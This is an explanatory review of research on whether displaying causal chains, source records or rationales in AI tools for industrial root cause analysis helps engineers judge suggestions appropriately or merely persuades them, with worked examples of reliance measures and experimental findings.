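# Does showing the causes behind an AI recommendation help users judge whether it applies? Explanation in industrial decision-support tools

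## What these tools recommend, and how to measure whether users judge them well

Industrial decision-support tools for quality work search a company's records of past failures and suggest a likely cause or remedy for a new one. The engineer has to decide whether the suggestion applies, meaning whether the old cause or remedy also holds for the new failure. Many tools display supporting information, such as the old report, a chain of causes, or a few sentences on why the tool picked the suggestion. Methods that present reasons for a model's output in terms a person can follow are called explainable AI (XAI). Such displays may help the engineer decide, or they may only make the suggestion more convincing, and choosing a measure that distinguishes these two effects takes some care.

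### The records behind the suggestions

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) deals with failures that have not happened yet. Engineers draw up a table of the ways a product or process could fail and enter an effect, a cause and a countermeasure for each. *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* (Bahr, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the team rates how severe the effect is, how probable the cause is and how hard the failure is to detect, each from 1 to 5, and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. Ratings of 4, 3 and 5, for example, give 60 out of a possible 125.

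An 8D report deals with a failure that has already happened, following a procedure that Ford introduced. *8D report*, a guide from the quality-software vendor Siemens, lists the eight steps, or "disciplines": form a team, describe the problem, contain it, find the root cause, choose corrective actions, implement them, prevent recurrence, and review the work. In the fourth step, root cause analysis, the team investigates why the failure happened in enough depth to prevent its return. It repeatedly asks "why?" about how the defect was produced and, separately, about how it escaped to the customer. The team then verifies that the problem is present when the supposed cause is present and absent when the cause is absent. An AI tool's suggestion applies to a new case if it would pass that test there.

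Investigations of this sort often take several months at Volvo Penta, which supplies industrial and marine power systems, according to *Explainable AI for Decision Making* (Kaneby and Norell, 2025). The company documents them at length but had no systematic way to find relevant old ones. Engineers therefore often investigated similar problems separately, which is a good reason to build a search tool.

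However, the archive may not record what caused a failure. Wang (2026), in *Agentic Systems for Failure Attribution and Root Cause Analysis*, studied automotive warranty cases, where workshops typically record what they repaired or replaced, not which component failed first. Manual review of 628 candidate records of engine exchanges found 333 that involved the cylinder head gasket. The repair labels alone would have shown only engine exchanges. If a tool retrieves such a record, someone still has to work out the cause of the failure.

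### One suggestion from start to finish

In this invented example, a coolant pump leaks at the housing joint, and a technician files a report. The archive has a report of an older leak on a similar pump, which a team traced to low bolt torque. The low torque led to uneven clamping, which let the gasket relax and leak. In the new case, the torque log is normal. The plant has changed its coolant, and nobody knows yet that the new coolant has made the gasket swell.

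Many recent tools for this job use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents retrieved by a search. Most of the preparation happens before a failure occurs. Kaneby and Norell started from 6,570 quality reports, which describe defects, and 1,699 linked root cause analyses. A language model rewrote each quality report as a uniform summary, and a second model turned the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar wording or meaning. Bahr and colleagues do the equivalent for FMEA tables. Their program starts from a failure mode, joins the linked effect, cause, countermeasure and process step into one passage, and embeds it. *Design and Implementation of a Knowledge-Based Assistance System for Smart Failure Management* (Caglar, 2026) describes a prototype that splits old 8D reports and FMEA sheets into failure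 description, cause and corrective action, so that users can retrieve each part separately.

When the new pump report arrives, the tool embeds it too and ranks the archive by similarity. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product *a·b* of two embeddings *a* and *b* divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *SemiFA* (2026), a framework for analysing semiconductor defects, applies this measure to embeddings of defect images, each 768 numbers long, and retrieves the five most similar past cases with their root-cause narratives. In the pump example, the old leak ranks first because both reports describe the same symptom on the same kind of part. RAG relies on the assumption, stated by Kaneby and Norell, that semantically similar text is the relevant knowledge, but a report of a leak from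 loose bolts reads much like one of a leak from a swollen gasket.

Next, the language model drafts an answer from the new report, the retrieved records and its instructions. Other inputs vary widely between tools. The model in *SemiFA* also receives recent equipment alarms and process readings, and it returns a ranked list of hypotheses with supporting evidence. A tool that works from text alone would not have access to the pump's torque log. It might write, "Likely cause: insufficient bolt torque at the housing joint. Retighten to specification."

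The engineer must then accept or reject the suggestions. ReliaSoft's *Using AI assistance with FMEAs*, the help page of a commercial product, describes a window with ten suggestions from the database and ten generated by the model. The user selects some and clicks "Add". The page strongly advises users to evaluate relevance from their own experience, which is sound advice but doesn't help them do it. In Caglar's prototype, users review and refine the suggested causes, and the outcomes they validate go back into the knowledge base. This improves the archive when users are right, but a wrong acceptance can affect later cases. If the engineer wrongly accepts low torque as the cause of the pump leak, the archive gains a second pump leak with that cause, which later searches can return.

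### What a tool can put on the screen

The simplest thing to show is the source record, the past report that the suggestion came from. In Bahr and colleagues' FMEA chatbot, clicking "context" shows the retrieved entries. An engineer who opens an old pump report, for example, can compare the pump model, the operating hours and, if the report lists it, the coolant with those of the current case.

A tool can also show the causal chain, the sequence of physical events that leads from root cause to failure. In the pump example, low bolt torque leads to uneven clamping, then gasket relaxation, then the leak. An engineer can check every link. One who reads "low bolt torque" and opens the torque log will find that the torque on the pump on the bench was not low, and will drop the suggestion. But the chain is mechanically sound and true of the old pump, so an engineer who finds it convincing may never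 open the log. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the social sciences know about explanation, classes extracting and displaying a causal chain as causal attribution, which is not necessarily explanation, although a person may build an explanation from the chain. Here the engineer still has to compare the old pump with the one on the bench.

The system rationale, by contrast, is the tool's explanation of why it chose this suggestion, for instance "highest similarity score; matching terms: coolant loss, housing joint, gasket". Wang argues that in a disputed warranty case the reviewer needs to see whether a label came from a symptom, a repair action, a parts clue, a similar case or a domain rule. That seems right, because an engineer who learns that the match rests on symptom words alone has a reason to look further before starting the repair.

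The rationale and the chain are easy to confuse because the word "because" is used for both. "The pump leaks because the coolant has swollen the gasket" gives the cause of the failure, while "the tool suggested low torque because two reports resemble each other" gives the cause of the AI's output. An explanation of the output, however detailed, does not establish what caused the failure. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a rather hostile critique of the field, argues that XAI by default "explains the model, not the world". It warns that users mistake patterns inside the model for causal relations outside it, and that words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage this mistake.

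Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add a distinction between explanation and justification that matters for text from language models. An explanation gives the actual reasons for a decision, while a justification gives good reasons for it, whether or not they played any part. Suppose the tool outputs: "Low torque is the likely cause, since uneven clamping relaxes the gasket over time." This reads like reasoning, and the gasket mechanics are sound, but it is wrong about this pump. It also may not be a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the output, because a similarity score put the old case at the top of the list. Even an entirely faithful rationale can leave the engineer with no idea whether the bolts were loose.

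### Counting good judgements

Appropriate reliance means accepting suggestions that are right for the case and rejecting those that are wrong for it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong suggestions, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude. A person can follow advice from an adviser they distrust, or reject a particular piece of advice from one they trust. So if engineers report on a questionnaire that they trust a tool more when it gives explanations, that does not show whether they judge its suggestions any better.

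The rate at which people follow the tool also doesn't show how well they judge its recommendations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the range of accuracy that a given rate allows. If an AI is right two times in three and people follow two thirds of its advice, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3%, when they override only correct advice, to 100%, when they override only wrong advice.

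Most researchers measure how well users judge recommendations by counting correct decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 16 measured decision accuracy, more than used any other measure. They object that accuracy does not show whether users relied on the tool appropriately. In a hypothetical example, a tool gives engineers 100 suggestions, of which 70 apply.

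| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of the 70 that apply | 50 (71%) | 63 (90%) |
| Accepted, of the 30 that do not apply | 12 (40%) | 21 (70%) |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 31 points | 20 points |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 68 | 72 |

The explanations have not made the engineers better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, although the higher accuracy in the last row would lead a manager to keep the explanations. With them, the engineers accept 13 more suggestions that apply and 9 more that do not. Accuracy rises because most of the tool's suggestions are right, so anything that encourages engineers to accept more of them tends to raise it. Accepting all 100 unread would give 70 correct decisions, more than the engineers made without explanations.

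The gain can therefore disappear if fewer suggestions apply. If acceptance rates stay the same but only half of the suggestions apply, as might happen after a change of product line, accuracy is 60% with explanations and 66% without. Explanations improve accuracy only when more than about 62% of suggestions apply. Even at 70%, they do net harm if a wrong acceptance is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a wrong rejection (13 divided by 9). That is quite plausible in quality work, where rejecting a good suggestion usually means carrying on with the investigation, but accepting a bad one can lead staff to retighten bolts and close the report while the pumps go on leaking.

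The gap between the rates is also an imperfect measure, because it has to shrink as both rates approach 100%. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate discrimination, the ability to tell two things apart, from the readiness to say yes. Under standard assumptions, this method corrects for the shrinking gap. On its scale, the engineers' discrimination falls only from 0.82 to 0.76. The explanations in this example mostly made people readier to accept recommendations.

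*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with real people. In the experiment, 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw the separate verdicts that the AI had reached from the photographs and from the specifications, with a written explanation for each. The first group made correct decisions 61.8% of the time and the second 66.9%, both below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI. The second group followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), but it also followed wrong advice more often (64.6% against 56.2%), so the gap between the two rates barely changed, from about 12 points to 13. The difference on wrong advice could be chance, since a test across all four groups in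 the experiment did not detect one. The data show no sign that the richer display helped people spot errors.

Acceptance rates have a further weakness. If the engineer already suspected the bolts before opening the tool, accepting the torque suggestion shows very little about the tool's influence. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a judgement first, then show the advice, then ask again, and they count only the cases where the first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is right. This yields two rates:

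- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stood firm.

A display that merely persuades users to follow the AI should raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues used these measures in a study of 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews, with or without highlighting of the words that influenced the AI's classification. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance and did not simply make people follow the AI more. They may be right, but the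 rise in AI reliance is right at the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and failing to detect a drop in self-reliance is weaker evidence than showing that there was none.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure over- and under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten score it from the final decision alone, ten use the two relative rates, and two measure how far the AI sways people for better or worse. The choice affects the result. For example, an engineer who suspected the bolts from the start and then accepts the torque suggestion counts as over-reliant under the first method but is excluded from the relative rates. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used lay participants, who mostly had no professional stake in the task.

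Applying this in a factory raises problems that a used-car experiment does not have. A price is either reasonable or not, but a leak has many possible causes. An engineer can correctly reject low torque as the cause and then wrongly blame a scratched flange. The experimenter also knows the right answer in advance, whereas plant engineers find out whether they were right when they verify the cause in the fourth 8D step, or, as Siemens notes, when further defects escape and show that the root cause they had identified was wrong. To measure its own acceptance rates, a company has to record both accepted and rejected suggestions and review them after the investigations close.

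## Theory: why seeing causes might help users check a suggestion, or only persuade them

A causal chain lists the events that must have happened if the old cause is at work again. Many of them leave traces, such as a logged torque, a wear mark or a temperature record, and if an expected trace is missing, the suggestion probably does not apply. Without the chain, the engineer has to work out what would count against the suggestion. The argument against showing causes is that they also make a good story, and people tend to find a claim more believable once someone has told them how it could be true.

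### Explanations as a means of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Its main example is an AI that solves a maze. If the AI says only that the maze has a way out, a person must either believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding a path. Most explanations in the research literature don't allow this kind of check. For example, highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the AI's verdict, but they don't establish whether the reviewer liked the film.

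To support the argument, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In five of them the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24 it did not, and no explanation clearly produced such a gain. In three of those 24 the team did outperform both the person and the AI, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results were published. The five successes were also a maze task and four kinds of question answering, which are very different from diagnosing a machine.

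By this standard, a causal chain is better at exposing a wrong suggestion than at confirming a right one. If a necessary link is missing, the failure did not happen that way, but another cause may be responsible even if every link the engineer can observe is present. Fok and Weld's example of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze shows why. They conjecture that drawing the paths to all three exits would help a person check the AI's choice, but drawing only the path to the chosen exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the other two. Finding a root cause usually requires a similar comparison, so if a tool shows the chain for only one cause, the engineer still has to do much of the checking.

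They also point out that spotting a bad explanation may save no time, because the person then has to solve the problem from scratch. This matters less in quality work, because an engineer who rejects a wrong repair has avoided doing that repair, even though they still don't know the cause.

Checking also takes knowledge and records. Fok and Weld connect their argument to older research on groups, which found that a member with the right answer can win over the others only if the group has a shared vocabulary and enough information, the others know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member has the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it. In a factory, the information may well be the weak point. If nobody logged the bolt torque on the leaking pump, a causal chain that begins with low torque gives the engineer very little to check.

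Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it matters more that an explanation is checkable than that it is faithful, meaning that it reports how the system reached its answer. Even if a language model writes a causal chain after a similarity score has picked the old record, the chain can still direct the engineer to the right log. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system is good at.

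### What a check costs

An explanation that users can check helps them judge a suggestion only if they check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice about effort. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or accept it unchecked, and tends to choose whichever seems to give the most benefit for the effort.

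Suppose, using invented figures for a quality department, that 20% of suggestions are wrong, acting on a wrong one wastes 10 hours, and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones. Before subtracting the time it takes, a check then saves an average of 0.20 × 0.80 × 10 = 1.6 hours, ignoring right suggestions that it leads the engineer to reject. If the engineer has to search the old report to find out what to look for, and the check takes three hours, checking loses an average of 1.4 hours per suggestion. If a displayed chain of causes cuts the check to half an hour, checking saves an average of 1.1 hours.

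| Policy, for 100 suggestions | Hours spent checking | Hours wasted on wrong suggestions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Check each one, without a chain | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| Check each one, with a chain | 50 | 40 | 90 |

Without the chain, then, the engineer does better to accept every suggestion, even though that includes all 20 wrong ones. Fok and Weld think researchers should judge such behaviour by the strategy, not by the outcome of each case. They define reliance as appropriate when a person accepts advice from a system that is more likely than the person to be right. The better strategy also depends on the stakes, and if a wrong suggestion wastes more than about 19 hours, even the three-hour check is worth doing.

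Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and this path went through a wall whenever the exit was wrong. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, highlighting the path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In 50 by 50 mazes, which are hard to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 participants accepted no wrong exits.

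People accepted more wrong exits when the experimenters spelled out the path in words ("left, up, right") than when they highlighted it, but no more than when they gave no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues infer that the hard-to-read explanation did not act as an extra signal to trust the AI. This is decent evidence against the idea that explanations always make people more trusting. However, a string of directions is hardly a fluent story, so we can conclude little from this about explanations that read as one.

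The mazes also made explanations easier to check than an archive of past failures would, because every wrong answer had a visible flaw in its path. A causal chain from an old report may have no flaw even when it doesn't apply to the new machine, since it was true of the old one. The engineer can see from the display what to look up on the new machine, and knowing this may be most of the work of checking or very little of it, depending on how good the plant's records are.

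### Similar symptoms and similar causes

Research on how people use past cases gives a separate reason to think that causes are the right thing to show. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), 30 students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk with featherless arrows and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. Some new stories resembled an old one on the surface but had a different plot. In one of these, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise, and he then shoots her with a bolt that carries them. Others shared the plot but not the characters. In one, a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, offers to sell computers to its neighbour, and wins a promise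 of peace.

Surface matches reminded the students of the original story 78% of the time, and plot matches only 44%. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how well one could draw conclusions about one story from the other. They rated plot matches higher, at 4.40 compared with 2.80 for surface matches. The instructions had warned against superficial resemblances, which may have steered the ratings, but Gentner and colleagues removed the warning in a later experiment and report the same split across their studies. People seem to recall cases by surface similarity but use similarity of plot to judge whether conclusions carry over.

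A search tool that ranks reports by similar wording shares the weakness of human memory, and may make it worse because it can return many more cases that look right. But people did well at the second step, judging the match, when they could see how events led to one another in both stories. An engineer who sees only "coolant leak, housing joint" for the old case can compare only symptoms. A causal chain shows how the old fault developed, which is half of what the engineer needs to compare causes.

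Expertise probably also helps people reject poor matches. Gentner and colleagues cite work by Novick in which expert mathematicians, like novices, often thought first of problems that were only superficially similar, but the experts discarded them sooner. They also cite a contrary result by Reed, whose participants sometimes rated superficially similar mathematics problems as more useful than ones with the same structure. Gentner and colleagues suggest that those participants lacked the knowledge to recognise a sound match, which would be a worry for a tool aimed at new staff.

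The example of hawks and missiles does not represent all remindings. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1995), in *MAC/FAC*, note that remindings are often mundane, as when one bicycle reminds a person of another. Two leaks at the same joint of similar pumps will often have the same cause, so a search by symptoms will work well enough. Comparing causes helps when similar symptoms have different causes.

### Testing how far a suggestion holds

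Instead of showing the conditions and leaving the engineer to check them, a tool could vary the conditions itself and see whether its suggestion changes. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, proposed a version of this. By "epistemic warrant" they mean the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support. They distinguish four levels:

- *No warrant*: the recommendation lacks support even in the situation as the user described it.
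- *Conditional warrant*: it has support there, but not in some more specific version of the situation, which they call a refinement.
- *Basic warrant*: it survives every reasonable refinement, but not some broader or neighbouring situation.
- *Strong warrant*: it survives all of these.

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from the model's behaviour. They repeat a question ten times, reword it and swap the order of the options, then pose eight narrower versions and eight broader or related ones. In one of their examples, the question is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. A narrower version would ask about engineering students, and a related one about high-school students. If the recommendation flips under repetition or rewording, they give it no warrant. If it flips only in a narrower version, its warrant is conditional, and the user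 has to work out which version matches their situation. This is the central question for an engineer deciding whether an old repair applies to a new failure. If the model stops suggesting low torque once the prompt includes a normal torque reading, the engineer knows to measure the torque.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on seven language models, using 100 choices with no easily checked right answer. The best model gave 25 recommendations with no warrant, and the worst gave 81. For six of the seven models, people agreed more on recommendations with stronger warrant, though agreement doesn't mean the recommendations were right. Experts had set or confirmed the level of warrant in advance for 40 further questions, and the best model's result matched theirs 60% of the time.

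The method is limited in diagnosis because a model that doesn't account for a relevant condition will give the same recommendation whether or not the condition holds, so the recommendation will appear to have strong warrant. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that model error can distort the result, and that testing too few variations can only overstate warrant. They suggest that organisations use their own expertise to choose the variations, which seems essential here. They did not test whether people who see the result make better decisions.

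### Why a causal story may persuade instead

All of this assumes that the engineer treats the chain as something to test. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments that suggest otherwise. People who explain how something might be true, or merely imagine it, become more confident that it is true. Koehler argues that people explain a hypothesis by temporarily assuming it and asking how well it fits the evidence. This leads them to see the problem in terms of the hypothesis, read ambiguous evidence in its favour and search for information that bears on it. Their confidence in it rises at the expense of alternatives that are still viable. That would be damaging in root cause analysis, where the difficulty is to keep several possible causes in view.

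Koehler's review concerns people who produce the explanation themselves, whereas the user of a tool reads one. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested readers. They gave 130 people five claims, such as that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. Half of the participants also read an explanation. For the Black Death claim, they read that people stayed at home and kept away from the infected, and that the rich fled to the country. Average confidence in the claims was 70.0 out of 100 with an explanation and 58.9 without. The Black Death explanation describes how quarantine would have worked but contains no evidence that it ended the plague.

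In a second experiment, with 52 people, a character in a dialogue made the claims, and participants who read his explanations also rated him as more reliable (58.4 against 45.0). A later experiment found that an explanation raised belief more when the source's reliability was low. This response may be reasonable, since a person who can explain a claim often knows more about it than one who can't. But a language model can write a smooth causal account of almost any suggestion, right or wrong, so producing one is much weaker evidence of knowledge. The participants also had no log to open, so the results show how people respond to an explanation they can't easily check.

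People are also poor judges of how well they understand causes, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. In their study, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. Their ratings dropped afterwards. They had overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures, and later studies found the illusion in experts as well. Receiving an explanation may strengthen the illusion. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may mistake a shallow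 explanation for a deep one if they believe in the authority of its source. An engineer who feels that an explanation has made sense of the leak therefore has less reason to inspect the gasket.

Making engineers write down why they think the old case matches may make them worse at judging the match. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, tested something similar with Gentner's stories. In their second experiment, with 128 people, those who did not write reasons rated plot matches about one point higher than surface matches on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who wrote reasons first, the gap was only 0.4, almost entirely because they rated the surface matches higher. They had mostly listed similarities, about eight for every difference. In the first experiment, 42% of the claims that two stories shared a deeper causal structure were wrong.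 The loss of discrimination was statistically significant only in the second experiment, and only narrowly, but it is still a reason to worry about forms that ask users for a "reason for accepting".

This need not contradict Rozenblit and Keil, whose participants rated their own understanding lower after writing explanations, because Koehler and Sieck's group studied belief in a claim or a match. An engineer could discover that they understand gaskets less well than they thought and still become more confident that the bolts were loose.

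### Where the two accounts disagree

The two accounts are compatible to some extent, and the cost-benefit calculation shows how both could hold at once. The chain cuts the time a check takes to half an hour, but it may also make the suggestion look better than it is. Suppose that reading it leads the engineer to think only 5% of such suggestions are wrong, when the true figure is 20%. The engineer then expects a check to save 0.05 × 0.80 × 10 = 0.4 hours, which is less than the half hour it takes, and skips it, although it would actually save 1.6 hours on average. Whether the display helps depends on which effect is larger.

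Both accounts predict that users will accept more correct suggestions, so a rise in acceptance can't distinguish them. Overall accuracy can't either, because it can improve merely because people follow more of the advice, as *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows formally. The accounts differ on the following points.

| What an experiment could vary or record | If the chain mainly helps people check | If the chain mainly persuades |
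|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion, and the user can easily look up the condition that fails | Users accept it less often than without a chain | Users accept it more often |
| Wrong suggestion, and no record of that condition exists | The chain makes little difference | Users still accept it more often |
| Cost of a mistake goes up | Users check more, and the chain helps more | Little changes, because users see nothing to doubt |
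| What users do before deciding | They open more logs and compare more details | They open fewer and decide sooner |

The second row is probably the most informative, because it removes the chance to check but keeps the story intact. The last row matters because engineers may use the chain differently. If half use it to check and half simply believe it, the average acceptance of wrong suggestions may not change, and researchers who recorded only final decisions would conclude that the chain had no effect.

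## Experiments comparing AI advice with and without an explanation

Researchers test what an explanation adds by giving two groups the same AI advice and showing the explanation to only one. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of such experiments from 27 articles. Its comparison of advice with and without an explanation covers 7,706 people. On average, explanations raised accuracy by a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

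An SMD is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, which lets researchers pool results from tasks of different difficulty. If individual scores on a task have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of about one point. With an SMD of that size and bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would have about a 52.5% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen person who saw only the advice.

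Haag also compared people who had AI advice and explanations with people who had no AI support, and found an SMD of 0.52. This figure combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, and the advice seems to account for most of it.

Even 0.09 is probably too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, checking, for example, how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. In experiments at low risk of bias, the SMD was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. In those at high risk, it was 0.28. Only four of the 33 experiments were at high risk, but without them the average falls to 0.07 and the interval (-0.01 to 0.15) includes zero.

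The pooled result has changed little as evidence has accumulated. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found an SMD of 0.07 across nine articles, but the interval ran from -0.15 to 0.30, so they couldn't tell whether explanations helped or hurt. Haag had nearly eight times as many participants for this comparison and could rule out a large average effect in either direction. Single experiments can still differ greatly from the average. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports a manufacturing task in which explanations cut the median error rate by a factor of five.

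Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation:

| Type of explanation | SMD compared with advice alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs influenced the AI's answer | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples from the data | 0.07 | -0.14 to 0.27 |
| What change to the case would reverse the answer (a counterfactual) | -0.02 | -0.26 to 0.21 |

Only the effect of highlighting inputs is distinguishable from zero, but the three effects don't differ significantly, so the table isn't evidence that highlighting inputs works best. None of the three explanation types is a causal chain. Highlighted inputs and counterfactuals are forms of system rationale, since they describe how the model behaves, and similar examples are closest to a source record. Haag's average therefore provides a good deal of evidence about explaining a model's output, but very little about explaining why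 a pump leaks.

It also measures only accuracy, on tasks where people choose from a fixed set of answers. Accuracy can rise without better judgement, as in the invented example of 100 suggestions. Experiments that report results separately for right and wrong advice are more informative.

### Following right advice and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), an early and influential experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions and judged the tone of beer and book reviews. Schemmer and colleagues count it among the studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. One variant, which had a better effect on reliance, explained only the AI's top answer when the AI's confidence was high, but explained the top two when it was low. An engineer's tool could similarly show the chains for two rival causes whenever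 the archive supports both.

Later results were mixed. In their paper on appropriate reliance, Schemmer and colleagues list five previous studies that explained single predictions by marking the inputs that mattered most. Two found that this improved reliance, two found that it made reliance worse, and one found no effect.

Their own experiment tested highlighting in 16 hotel reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. If highlighting had only made people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out. Instead, people who saw highlighting finished 2.5 percentage points more accurate than their unaided first answers, while people who saw only the advice finished 1.6 points less accurate. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.02), which is modest evidence that highlighting improved judgement.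 However, final accuracy was not much better than guessing, at 56.3% with highlighting and 53.9% without, and these two figures did not differ significantly.

Explanations written by language models are closer to what a new quality tool would display, but the evidence on them is less favourable. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for social ventures. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 submissions. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), lists 72 experts and 156 community screeners. One group worked without AI advice, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each submission, and a third saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

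Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with AI support were 19 percentage points more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding a written rationale made them even more likely to do so, but did not improve their decisions compared with the recommendation alone. Evaluators agreed more with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. The researchers suggest that people took coherence as a sign of quality.

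Wright's (2026) trade-press article, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version of the paper with results less favorable to explanations. In the 2025 version, both AI groups outperformed the evaluators who worked alone. In the newer one, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions, because evaluators who read rationales were more likely to follow mistaken advice to reject. Wright quotes the paper's claim that the rationales "suppress productive overrides", meaning cases where a person correctly overrules the AI.

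This is the best evidence so far for the persuasion account, because the evaluators were judging real submissions and could have checked each rationale against the text. However, a rejection counted as "mistaken" if an independent expert panel disagreed with it, and nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed. Whether an idea is promising is also much harder to check than whether a bolt was tight.

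*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes from the experiment that the cleanest design for screening ideas is to withhold rationales. Doing the same for root cause analysis seems too hasty. An evaluator without the rationale can still judge the whole submission, but an engineer who sees only "retighten the bolts" lacks the information about the old case that would show what to compare.

### Feeling informed and judging well

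Several experiments suggest that the explanations people find clearest aren't the ones that help them most. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested 274 people with AI advice, either alone or accompanied by highlighted features, examples or both. No explanation style improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. The styles that included examples appeared to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong recommendations.

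*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a chat interface where users could ask about whatever puzzled them. In the experiment, 306 people decided on loan applications with advice from an AI. Both interfaces offered several kinds of explanation, such as which features mattered most and what would happen if the applicant's details were different. The chat interface led to somewhat better understanding and higher trust, but users of both interfaces relied too much on the AI, and they did so even more when a language model powered the chat. The researchers think the illusion of explanatory depth may be the cause.

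Explanations that users find harder to understand can still improve their decisions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes another loan experiment, with 288 participants. They found counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations, but counterfactuals raised their overall accuracy. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also increased reliance and reduced mental effort. Highlighted features did not improve accuracy. This is a single experiment, and Haag's pooled estimate for counterfactuals is close to zero, but the result is another reason not to choose a display by asking engineers which one they found clearest.

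### Wrong explanations

An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. Suppose a tool correctly identifies a swollen gasket as the cause of the pump leak but lists overheating as the cause of the swelling, when the real cause is the new coolant. An engineer who checks the temperature record and finds nothing unusual may reject the correct advice.

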